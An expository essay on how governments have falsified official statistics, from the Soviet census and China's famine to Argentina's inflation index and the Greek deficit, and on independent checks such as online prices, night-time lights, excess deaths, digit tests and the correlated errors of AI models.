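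The statisticians who ran the replacement census in January 1939 knew that their predecessors had been punished. Stalin announced a population of 170 million that March, before they had finished processing the returns, and the official total was 170.6 million. That implied growth of about 2.6% a year in the two years since the suppressed count, after a decade in which growth had averaged about 1%. Some of the acceleration was real, because births had risen after the government banned abortion in 1936, but historians who have studied the archives think that officials also padded the total, perhaps by two or three million. Officials also disguised the size of the camps by assigning many prisoners to regions where they did not live. The punishments of 1937 had therefore led to interference while the census forms were being processed, rather than at publication.

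Even the padded 1939 census contained evidence of the famine. In 1946 the American demographer Frank Lorimer compared its published results with those from 1926 and estimated that about 5 million more people than normal had died between the two counts. He did not have the 1937 results, which remained in the archives until Soviet scholars began to publish them around 1990.

### Harvest reports in China

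Soviet leaders knew the true count and hid it. During China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in 1958 to rapidly industrialise and collectivise the country, the leaders themselves received false figures because officials at every level had reason to exaggerate the harvest.

During China's Great Leap Forward, the government merged farms into large communes and made them compete for record yields. In September 1958, a county in the southern region of Guangxi claimed about 65 tonnes of rice from one-fifteenth of a hectare, several hundred times a normal yield. Local officials produced such records by digging up ripening plants from many fields and packing them into one for visitors to see. At the end of the year, the government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost double that of 1957. It cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959 and now gives it as 200 million.

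Villagers had little to gain from exaggerating the harvest and tried to keep some grain back. But their leaders answered to commune officials, who had seen the government punish hundreds of thousands of critics as "rightists" in 1957. An official who reported an ordinary harvest looked disloyal or lazy if a neighbour reported a huge one. County and provincial leaders also wanted promotion. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that provinces took more grain from the villages, and suffered worse famine, when their leaders were junior members of the party's Central Committee who could still hope for full membership. Local statisticians could not easily correct the inflated figures, because they worked under the party committees whose success they were measuring.

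Modest exaggeration at each level of government can compound into a large one. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes, and the village, commune, county and province each add 15% to the figure before passing it on. The figure that reaches the capital is 100 × 1.15⁴, or about 175 tonnes. If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, it takes 52 tonnes and leaves the villagers 48, whereas an honest report would have left them 70.

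The figures that the Chinese government has since published show something similar on a national scale.

| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | Taken by the state | Left in the villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 147 |
| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 141 |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 103 |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 93 |

Between 1957 and 1959 the harvest fell by 13%, but the grain left in the villages fell by 30%. The state sold some of its grain back to rural areas, so the villages' true loss was a little smaller. It also exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959, and planners who believed there was a surplus had reduced the area sown with grain.

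The leadership had begun to correct its policies in early 1959. That July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong to criticise the exaggeration and the harm it caused. Mao dismissed him and started a new campaign against officials with similar doubts, so honest reporting became more dangerous just as the harvest was failing. When the state's collectors found less grain than reported, officials accused peasants of hoarding, searched their homes and beat them. In Xinyang, a prefecture of about 8 million people where perhaps a million died, local officials stopped people from leaving and intercepted letters that described the famine.

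The government also suppressed its own later attempt to count the dead. According to *Tombstone*, a history by the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, three senior officials compiled the provinces' population figures in 1961 and found a loss of tens of millions of people. The report went only to Mao and to the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, and Zhou ordered the officials to destroy it. By then the state had almost stopped publishing statistics, and it did not resume regular publication for about twenty years.

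### How the deaths came to light

Demographers found the missing deaths with figures that had nothing to do with the harvest. Leaving migration aside, the number of people who died between two censuses is

deaths = first census + births − second census.

China held censuses in 1953 and 1964, but kept most of the 1964 results secret until the early 1980s. Local registers had also missed many births. In 1982 the government asked more than 300,000 women about every child they had borne, and their answers let demographers reconstruct how many children were born each year, including the famine years. At 1957 birth rates, a woman would have had about 6.4 children over her lifetime, compared with about 3.3 at 1961 rates.

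A hypothetical province had 50 million people at the first census and 57 million at the second. If the survey of mothers implies 20 million births in between, 13 million people must have died. If the registers recorded only 10 million deaths, they missed 3 million. An office could repeat the calculation by age group to see how many people died at each age.

This worked because the sources had independent errors. An official who exaggerated a harvest in 1959 had no influence on what a mother remembered in 1982 about her son's birth. Her memory could be wrong by a year or so, but she had no reason to err in a way that supported the official's story. But the survey couldn't include women who had died in the famine, so demographers had to assume that those women's birth rates resembled the survivors'.

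The government also released death rates for the famine years. The rate rose from 10.8 deaths per 1,000 people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. By these figures, about 15 million more people died between 1958 and 1961 than would have died at the 1957 rate. But death registers were least reliable where the famine was most severe. In 1984 the demographer Ansley Coale corrected for unregistered deaths and estimated 27 million extra deaths, and Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated 30 million. Later estimates range from under 20 million to 45 million, because researchers disagree about how many deaths the registers missed and how many people would have died anyway. The famine itself is not in doubt, but the evidence came more than twenty years too late to help its victims.

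### Argentina's price index

Argentina's government corrupted its inflation figures at the coding and estimation stage. Inflation had reached 12.3% in 2005, and in 2006 the government began to pressure the staff of the National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC). According to *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016), officials asked for the names of the shops where INDEC collected its prices, although the law kept those names confidential. They also wanted INDEC to replace items automatically when they became expensive, and to use prices from the government's list of controlled prices even if a shop did not stock the goods.

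Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index, refused. The government suspended her in January 2007 and formally dismissed her the next month. Her replacement was an assistant to Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of commerce. Official monthly inflation immediately fell from 1.1% to 0.4%. INDEC stopped publishing some of the detailed series, and it announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed what they were. Many commentators recalled Bevacqua's dismissal when President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025.

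In GlobalCapital's 2011 article *ARGENTINA*, Bevacqua said the main motive was the 2007 presidential election. She also said one official had justified the intervention as a way to pay less to holders of inflation-linked bonds. The economist Miguel Kiguel estimated that the low figures had reduced the national debt by $22 billion. By 2011, however, the state pension system held most of that debt, so much of the loss fell on Argentines.

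Official inflation ran about 10 percentage points below unofficial estimates on average, and the error accumulated. If prices rise by 20% a year and an index shows 10%, after six years prices have tripled but the index has risen by only 77%. A poverty line updated with that index would be about 40% too low, and many poor families would drop out of the poverty count. INDEC stopped publishing the poverty rate in 2014.

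### Resistance and contradictions

INDEC employees held a public protest every month from February 2007 and told journalists what had happened inside the office. In July the government dismissed Cynthia Pok, who ran the national household survey, and in 2008 government supporters physically attacked some of the protesters. Several provinces continued to publish their own price indices despite pressure to stop.

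The falsified index also contradicted INDEC's other figures. In 2009 the president asked five public universities to review the office's work. According to GlobalCapital, four did not publish their findings because they depended on state money and feared retribution. The University of Buenos Aires, which had more autonomy, put its report online. The university pointed out that INDEC's figures showed wages rising by 80% and prices by 28% between March 2007 and April 2010. If both were right, the average wage would have bought about 41% more after three years, with no comparable rise in productivity.

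Cavallo and colleagues found a similar contradiction at the end of 2012. The official consumer price index showed inflation of about 10%, but the price measure that INDEC used to calculate economic growth showed about 20%. Using 10% in that calculation would have implied that the economy had grown by more than 15% in a year, which nobody would have believed. To hide inflation completely, the government would have had to falsify all the related figures consistently. That is hard when people in separate departments produce the figures, but it might be easier if one AI system processed them all.

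In February 2011 the government began to act against private forecasters. Moreno gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain how they measured inflation, and sent their answers to INDEC for review. He relied on a law against misleading advertising. Some forecasters, including Bevacqua, were fined about 500,000 pesos, and at least one firm stopped publishing its estimates. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened the forecasters with criminal prosecution. To avoid these penalties, opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, published a monthly average of the private estimates under their own names.

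The IMF censured Argentina in February 2013 for the poor quality of its statistics. In January 2014 INDEC introduced a new index, which at first agreed with unofficial estimates but began to diverge within a few months. The falsification ended only when a new government took office in December 2015. INDEC's new director called the institute "scorched earth" and suspended the index, and Bevacqua returned as technical director. In January 2016 she said her team would need eight months to produce a new index. By then Argentina had gone almost nine years without a trustworthy official measure of inflation.

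### What people did with figures they distrusted

People who knew that the official figures were false could have ignored them, or believed them for lack of anything better. Cavallo and colleagues thought that a rational person would do neither. Someone who believes that official inflation is always 10 points too low can add 10 points and still learn something from it. In their model,

new belief = (1 − a − b) × old belief + a × unofficial figure + b × (official figure − perceived bias),

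where a and b are the weights that a person gives to each source. Suppose someone thinks inflation is 25%, believes that the official bias is −10 points, and hears only an official figure of 20%. The corrected figure is 20 − (−10), or 30%. If b is 0.4, the person's new belief is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 30, or 27%. A naive person with the same weight would have moved down to 23%.

They tested this in December 2012 in an online survey of 3,138 Argentine adults. A control group received no information. The others each read that inflation over the past year had been 10%, 20% or 30%, according either to INDEC or to private estimates. The researchers did not have to invent any of these figures, because INDEC's various series and the private estimates each included all three rates. They then asked all the respondents what inflation they thought there had been. The table shows the average answers. The control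 group's average was 28.3%.

| Figure that people read | From an official source | From an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People who read a higher official figure gave higher answers, so they clearly used the official figures, but they also corrected them upward. An official 10% produced almost the same average belief as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% about the same as an unofficial 30%, as the model predicts for people who think the official figure is 10 points too low. The match may be less exact than it looks, because with about 400 people in each group, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

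High inflation figures also changed people's answers more than low ones did. Compared with people who read an unofficial figure of 20%, those who read 30% gave answers 5.89 points higher, while those who read 10% gave answers only 2.51 points lower. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that the falsification was counterproductive because people's expectations rose more easily than they fell. The experiment cannot show that falsification caused this asymmetry, because it did not include a country whose official figures people trusted.

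The people in the survey were also unusually well placed to detect a bias. About 61% had a degree, compared with 16% of Argentine adults, and only 24% had voted for the president, who had won 54% of the vote. Cavallo and colleagues say the pattern remained when they reweighted the answers to match the population. One of the researchers co-founded the company that produced their main unofficial measure, an index of online prices, but the experiment did not depend on that index being accurate.

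This method of correction has two requirements that might not be met for a diffuse harm. People need an alternative figure to estimate the size of the bias, and the bias must be fairly steady. Argentines had many alternatives, and the gap between these and the official figure stayed near 10 points for years. Cavallo and colleagues acknowledge that people would learn much less from official figures if they did not know how the government altered them, and that they would do best to ignore a figure that had become pure noise. Readers could not correct a loneliness survey if its bias drifted and they had no other survey to compare it with.

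### INDEC in 2026

INDEC rebuilt its price index after 2015, and the current dispute is about methods and autonomy. The index still uses spending patterns from a 2004–05 household survey. INDEC had prepared a new version based on more recent patterns, but earlier in 2026 the government postponed it, and INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, left. Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026) links both events to renewed fears for the office's independence.

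Using old spending patterns can distort a price index when some prices rise much faster than others. If electricity, gas and transport go up by 60% in a year and everything else by 25%, an index that assumes households spend 10% of their money on those services shows inflation of 28.5%. If households now spend 20% on them, the true figure is 32%. The index would be 3.5 points too low even if every individual price in it were correct. The error would reverse in a year when the prices of those services rose more slowly than other prices.

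In September President Javier Milei criticised INDEC's figures on economic activity. Camarano, in *Del festejo al cuestionamiento del INDEC*, notes that Milei had previously used the office's figures to support his record, and began to question the activity series after it showed a fall of 2.9% in July. But people close to the president told La Nueva that he had pointed out how much the figures fluctuate, without criticising the method (*El Gobierno relativizó la volatilidad de los indicadores y no prevé cambios*, 2026). Monthly activity figures do fluctuate, so the complaint has some basis, but it would be more convincing if he had also made it when the figures were good.

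The government's spokesman, Adrián Ravier, accepted that some methods need updating but ruled out changes because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. His reason has some merit, since introducing a new method shortly before an election would invite accusations of manipulation. But a government could give the same reason if it were keeping the old method because it disliked what the new one would show. There would be less suspicion if INDEC itself had set the date for the change well in advance.

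Agustín Salvia, who directs a research centre on poverty at the Catholic University of Argentina, thinks the result did influence the decision. In La Arena's *Agustín Salvia* (2026), from December, he links the missing update to the government's wish to avoid raising inflation expectations. He also says that INDEC is not autonomous and works like a government department, although he does not dismiss all its figures. The government had acknowledged this weakness in July, when Ravier confirmed that it was considering a law to protect INDEC from manipulation. According to El Día's *El Gobierno evalúa “blindar” el INDEC para evitar manipulaciones* (2026), Ravier cautioned that this was only a proposal.

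The 2026 case is therefore much less serious than the 2007 one. There is no sign that anyone has invented prices or punished private forecasters. But the government could still decide when INDEC would adopt a better method, which professional independence is supposed to prevent.

### The Greek deficit

Greek governments had an incentive to understate borrowing, because the euro area's rules limit members' annual deficits to 3% of GDP. In the spring of 2009 the government told the European Union to expect a deficit of 3.7% for that year. The government elected in October raised the estimate to 12.5%, and by April 2010 it had risen to 13.6%. That November the statistical office, under a new head, put the deficit at 15.4%. bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) also gives 15.4% as the real deficit.

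Some of the increase reflected a collapsing economy, but much of it came from classification, the same step at which Argentina falsified its figures. A government can lower its deficit on paper by treating a loss-making state railway as an ordinary business, because the railway's borrowing then doesn't count as the state's. The November revision moved 17 public enterprises into the government's accounts. Eurostat had repeatedly questioned Greek figures before the crisis but had little power to inspect the underlying records. The change of government and lenders' loss of confidence did more than Eurostat's doubts to expose the real figures.

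Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked on statistics at the IMF, became head of the newly independent Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT) in August 2010. In November he sent Eurostat the revised figures without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Eurostat accepted them. *The European Union must defend Andreas Georgiou*, an article from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out that Greek governments later used the same figures and methods to negotiate loans and debt relief.

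### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011. They pursued separate accusations that Georgiou had inflated the deficit and that he had breached his duty by not holding the vote. The first accusation was useful to critics of the international loans, because an inflated deficit would mean that Greece had accepted years of spending cuts for nothing. Judges cleared him three times of inflating the deficit, the last in 2019, according to Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*. Xafa, a former IMF board member, supports Georgiou.

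Amstat News (2023), a magazine for American statisticians, reports that several investigating judges and prosecutors had proposed dropping the case about the vote before it first came to trial in 2016. The court acquitted Georgiou, but prosecutors had him tried again in 2017, and the court convicted him and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) records that the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018.

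The prosecution argued that Georgiou had bypassed colleagues who shared responsibility for the figures. Proto Thema's *prosecutor says greeces former statistics boss is guilty* (2017) quotes the prosecutor as saying he "wanted to turn Elstat into a one man's authority". Giving one person so much power is a reasonable concern, but the European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for methods and releases, and Bruegel describes the board's members as political appointees. A board vote for 13.6% would not have changed the deficit, which was 15.4%. Others could check Georgiou's work by examining his data and methods, as Eurostat did.

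Greek courts also convicted him in 2017 of "simple slander", the offence of damaging someone's reputation with a true statement. In May 2023, the Supreme Court annulled the decision upholding that conviction, Amstat News reports.

The European Court of Human Rights had ruled two months earlier that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial over the vote. The Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew its challenge in July. The Greek Supreme Court then agreed to reopen the case, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025). At the hearing on 19 September 2025, a deputy prosecutor accepted that the court had misread the Code of Practice in 2017. He proposed that the judges annul the conviction and end the prosecution without a retrial. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported in September 2026 that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction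 (*Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*).

Georgiou was vindicated almost sixteen years after he sent the figures. The prosecutions never changed the deficit figure, so they did little direct damage to the statistics. Their effect on other statisticians is harder to measure, but anyone deciding whether to publish an unwelcome number now knows that a Greek colleague spent most of those years in court over a figure that Eurostat had accepted. Greece's creditors secured a promise of help with his legal costs, but Bruegel notes that the resulting law covered them only if he won.

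### What people could see for themselves

Argentines found out within months that their inflation figures were false, while the size of China's famine took more than twenty years to establish. This was partly because Argentina had opposition parties, courts and a free press, which Mao's China lacked. People also experienced the two harms differently. Argentine shoppers saw prices rise each week, and anyone negotiating a wage or rent had to guess how much further they would rise. When the government announced 10% inflation, people could compare that figure with their own bills.

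Even so, their sense of how much prices had risen was less accurate than it felt. In 2013 the government froze the prices of many supermarket goods, and Cavallo and colleagues questioned shoppers in Buenos Aires about products they had just bought. The controlled products had risen by an average of 1.9% over the past year and the others by 21.7%, but people remembered much the same increase for both. People could tell from experience that the official figure was wrong, but they needed somebody to record prices to know by how much.

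Chinese villagers in 1960 knew far more than Argentine shoppers about the harm around them, but far less about how widespread it was. At the official national death rates, a village of 500 people would have had about five deaths in 1957 and about thirteen in 1960. Everyone there would have known the dead and known that they were hungry, but nobody could tell from those deaths whether the next province was starving or, as the newspapers claimed, enjoying a record harvest. Some places suffered little, so even an honest traveller could have brought back a reassuring report.

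The Greek deficit was even harder for people to notice in their own lives, because nobody feels the difference between 13.6% and 15.4% of GDP. It came to light because lenders and other euro members had money at stake and demanded better accounts. People harmed by a slow rise in depression or a slow fall in first jobs may have no weekly bill to compare with the national figure, and no creditor who will lose money if it is wrong.

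## Checks made outside the statistical office

When the people harmed have no way to test a figure themselves, someone outside the statistical office can measure the same thing independently. If the two results disagree, it isn't immediately clear which is wrong. Researchers usually settle this by trying their measure first in places where they trust the official figure, and only then in the place they suspect. They can estimate the official error as

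suspected bias = (official − outside) in the suspect place − (official − outside) in the trusted place.

The subtraction removes any error that the outside measure makes everywhere. It assumes that the measure works equally well in both places, which is the obvious point for critics to challenge.

### Supermarket prices in five countries

In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) applied this method to Argentina's inflation figures. From October 2007, software recorded the price of each product on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and combined the categories using the weights from each country's official price index. Venezuela's data had no categories, so he weighted every product there equally. He then compared the result with official inflation for the same kinds of goods,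 mainly food, drink and household products.

| Country | Official yearly inflation | Online yearly inflation | Official minus online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.19% | 3.00% | 0.19 points |
| Colombia | 3.73% | 4.88% | −1.15 points |
| Brazil | 5.91% | 4.72% | 1.19 points |
| Venezuela | 29.38% | 27.43% | 1.95 points |
| Argentina | 8.38% | 20.14% | −11.76 points |

In the first four countries, the online and official measures differed by up to two points, and neither was consistently higher. The gap in Argentina was six times the largest of these. By March 2011, Argentina's online index had more than doubled, while its official index had risen by 35%.

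Argentina's online and official price indexes moved together closely, which suggests that the gap between them did not come from an unrepresentative supermarket. Such a supermarket's prices would probably have risen and fallen at different times from the official index. When Cavallo built an index from one-third of each day's online inflation, it looked almost the same as the official one. He suspects that officials altered the total at the end of the process, when only a handful of people would see it, instead of altering thousands of prices.

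Cavallo also tested whether using different prices would close the gap. He used a second supermarket with richer customers, then only the 597 products that had been under price controls. He also priced the 45 foods in the official subsistence basket, whose cost rose by 91% online and 31% in the official figures. Even when he picked the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow category, the result was still often twice the official rate.

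Using online prices instead of official ones raised the estimated share of Argentines in extreme poverty in early 2011 from 2.5% to 6.7%, and the share in poverty from 9.9% to 25.9%. It lowered estimated economic growth from about 10% a year to 0.5%. These estimates are rougher than the inflation figures because they combine prices from a supermarket with the government's data on incomes and output.

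Collecting the prices from abroad mattered once the government began to fine private forecasters in 2011. Cavallo reports that most of the economists the government threatened stopped publishing, and that seven provinces announced an end to their own price indices. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) points out that the software could continue because it ran outside the country. Its coverage was limited, however. The main Argentine index came from one supermarket chain in one city, its categories made up less than half of the official basket, and most services had no prices online.

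### Light seen from space

Satellites can record how bright a country is at night, which provides a check on its reported economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) estimates how much reported gross domestic product (GDP) rises when this light increases by 1%, and whether the rise is larger in autocracies than in democracies, which serve as the trusted cases.

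Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies appear to overstate their economic growth by 35%, judging by changes in night-time light. For example, where light increases by 10%, democracies might typically report growth of 2% and autocracies 2.7%. The estimate is based on 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* A country that reported annual growth of 2.7% instead of 2% for 21 years would claim that its economy had grown by 75% when it had grown by 52%.

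Autocracies might also produce more for each extra light, perhaps because their industries differ. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017, an early draft) found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification did not explain the result. The timing of the gap is more persuasive, because it was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich to qualify for foreign aid and no longer had a reason to look poor. Martinez adds in the Harris School of Public Policy’s *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which others can verify. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption.

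The estimate is an average over many countries, so it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year. Light is also a poor measure of some kinds of growth, since a software company that doubles its output with AI may not use any more lighting.

### Excess deaths

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers checked official death tolls by calculating excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. The calculation does not depend on whether anyone tested the patient or what a doctor wrote as the cause of death.

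*Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) collected death counts from 103 countries and territories. It projected the normal number of deaths from 2015–2019 data, then divided the excess by the official COVID-19 toll. The ratio was 0.6 in Belgium and 0.7 in France, where reporting was known to be accurate. It was probably below one because social distancing had also prevented deaths from influenza. The ratio was 100 in Tajikistan and 4.5 in Russia, which had about 500,000 excess deaths by April 2021 and 110,000 official COVID-19 deaths.

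A high ratio could also mean that people were dying of other illnesses because hospitals were full. Peru is evidence against this as the main explanation. It had one of the worst outbreaks in the world, but its ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.0 when the government adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures.

In India, outside researchers estimated pandemic deaths years before the government released the data to test their estimates. The official COVID-19 death toll for 2020 and 2021 was about 480,000. Using records from 17 of India's 36 states and territories, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, put excess deaths at 4.74 million (range 3.31 to 6.45 million). The government repeatedly rejected such estimates, often because the data were incomplete or unofficial. It published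 the national death register for 2021 in May 2025.

Gupta and Banaji (2025), in *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India’s Covid-19 Tragedy?*, found that Indians had registered about 3.07 million more deaths in those two years than they would have at the 2019 rate. Many deaths in India go unregistered, so

excess deaths = excess registrations / share of deaths registered.

One official survey puts the share of deaths that were registered at 71.6%, which gives 4.3 million excess deaths. Another puts it at about 92%, which gives 3.3 million. Gupta and Banaji prefer the first, partly because in several states the register contains many more deaths than the second survey estimates. Even the lower figure is about seven times the official toll. The government's own register confirmed the outside estimates, but not until four years after the deadliest wave.

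The expected number of deaths is a matter of judgement. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany. They cut this to 122,000 after removing an unnecessary correction for missing records and projecting the trend with a straight line instead of a flexible curve. Only 100 of 194 countries had monthly national death counts, including six of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region, so models had to fill the gaps. The team estimated 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide for 2020 and 2021, against 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a rival study, put the total at 18.2 million. The two studies agreed on Russia, which had complete monthly records, but disagreed on India, where the records were incomplete.

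The World Health Organization (WHO) has since extended the count, and its *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020–2023, compared with 7.0 million reported. But by the end of 2025, only 18% of countries were sending WHO their death data within a year, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026).

Excess deaths are a poor measure of slow harm, though they work well for sudden disasters. If a harm has already been growing for five years, a trend fitted to those years will include it and project it forward as normal. If this method had been applied in 2010 to white Americans in midlife, whose death rate had been rising slowly for a decade, it might have shown no excess.

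### Digit tests

Some checks need no second measurement, only the official numbers themselves. In many sets of financial figures, the first digit is d with a probability of about

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of cases and 9 in only 4.6%. A budget item that grows by 5% a year starts with a 1 for about 14 years, as it goes from 100 to 200, but with a 9 for only about two, as it goes from 900 to 1,000. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits too evenly.

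In 2011 the economist Bernhard Rauch and colleagues tested the deficit and debt figures that EU countries had sent to Eurostat between 1999 and 2009 against Benford's law. Among the euro countries, Greece's figures deviated most. This is consistent with what Eurostat found about Greek accounts, but the Greek deficit was already widely known by 2011, so the test did not predict it. If such a test were applied at the usual 5% level to 27 countries that all reported honestly, one or two would be expected to fail by chance.

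The test is also meant to detect invented numbers, whereas the main offence in Greece was leaving numbers out. Omitting a state railway's borrowing changes the deficit, but the remaining numbers may all be genuine. The test would not catch an official who multiplied every figure by the same amount either, because Benford's law still holds after such a change.

Digit tests can miss even invented numbers. If an official made up 100 of 1,000 entries and used each first digit equally often, the share starting with 1 would fall from 30.1% to 28.2%. Chance alone could move that share by 2.8 points. Software could also generate false figures that follow Benford's law exactly. Digit tests can help an auditor decide which accounts to examine first, but they are weak evidence on their own.

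### Counting sources that share errors

Cavallo's supermarket data were useful because nothing that happened inside Argentina's statistical office could affect them. If an office and its outside checkers use similar AI models, they may lose some of this separation. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent sources that would be as informative as k correlated ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

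Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of sources' errors, which is different from the ρ in Meng's formula for survey error. The formula here follows from the variance of an average. If k sources have uncorrelated errors of equal variance, averaging them divides the variance by k. If the errors are correlated, that smaller variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
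|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

When the errors of five sources have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the five together provide only as much information as about 1.7 independent sources. Adding more sources soon adds little, because the effective number of independent sources can never exceed 1/ρ.

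The overlap in language models' errors appears to be well above the level at which this matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

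*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models, and adding more similar models could not have raised that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By the same measure, human panels on this and two similar tasks were equivalent to between four and six independent people.

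Larger panels have done little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kinds of task. Measured by how well it reproduced the whole spread of human opinion, instead of only the majority view, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. They also found that, in small panels, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel's errors more varied and its majority vote slightly more accurate.

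Buying models from different companies solves only part of the problem. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. The correlation was 0.53 between combinations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent combinations. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company.

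Better models make fewer mistakes, so a statistical office may still be right to prefer them, but staff can no longer rely on disagreement between models to find the mistakes that remain. If two models each misclassify 10% of yes-or-no records, independently, they will disagree on 18% of them, and staff can look at those. If two better models misclassify the same 2%, they will never disagree. Shared mistakes also make one AI system a poor auditor of another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model grading weaker models overestimated their accuracy because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

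These correlations come from tests on single items, and a national figure has other errors. Suppose half the variance in each source's error comes from AI coding, with a correlation of 0.4 between sources, and the other half comes from sampling, which is uncorrelated. The overall correlation is then 0.2, and five sources count as 2.8 independent ones. If all five took samples ten times as large, each would be more accurate, but most of the remaining error would come from AI coding, and the five would count as only 2.0. The formula can also overstate the number of independent sources, because a correlation ignores any constant error. If every model misses depression in 3% of medical notes, but in different notes, their errors may look unrelated even though their totals are all too low.

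### Checks that stay separate

Physical samples, such as blood tested for lead, are among the safest checks because the results do not depend on how a language model interprets a sentence. If a laboratory freezes part of each sample, someone else can repeat the measurement years later. However, samples can reveal only harms that leave a physical trace.

Death registers also stay largely separate, as long as the check uses the number of deaths. A registrar records a death because the family needs a certificate. The cause of death is more vulnerable, because a person or program has to interpret the doctor's words and choose a code. An AI system could misclassify suicides without changing the total number of deaths. The WHO estimates that only about a fifth of the 61 million deaths in 2023 had a meaningful recorded cause. Registers also don't protect against a government that controls the registrars,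 as the Soviet famine showed.

In-person counts, in which people visit homes, shops or schools and write down what they find, have their own errors, since some householders refuse to answer and interviewers sometimes misunderstand. There is no obvious reason for these errors to match a language model's, unless the interviewers use one to code their notes. The main drawback of in-person counts is their cost, which limits sample size. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points on an evenly divided question, so it can expose a large error in an AI-processed figure but not a small one.

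Some diffuse harms that AI might cause are easier to check outside the statistical office than others. Payroll tax receipts show what employers have paid, and could reveal a fall in first jobs if the records include workers' ages. Exams taken without AI would still test skills, and clinicians could assess mental health by interviewing a random sample of people in person. If people came to read a narrower range of sources, that change would leave the least evidence outside computers.

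### Can private data replace the office?

Outsiders measured Argentina's inflation better than its government did, but most outside checks borrow something from official statistics, so they can't fully replace a statistical office. Companies and universities can collect more prices than a statistical office, more often and more cheaply. By 2010, Cavallo and Rigobon's project was recording half a million US prices a day, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected about 80,000 a month or every two months.

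| Outside check | What it borrows |
|---|---|
| Online prices | Spending weights, and income and output data for the poverty and growth estimates |
| Night-time lights | Democracies' GDP figures, which show how much growth to expect from extra light |
| Excess deaths | Death registers and, in India, an official survey of how many deaths people register |
| Digit tests | The official figures themselves |

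Online prices need weights because a website shows what a product costs but not how many people buy it. Without weights, a rise in the price of vinegar would count as much as a rise in the price of bread.

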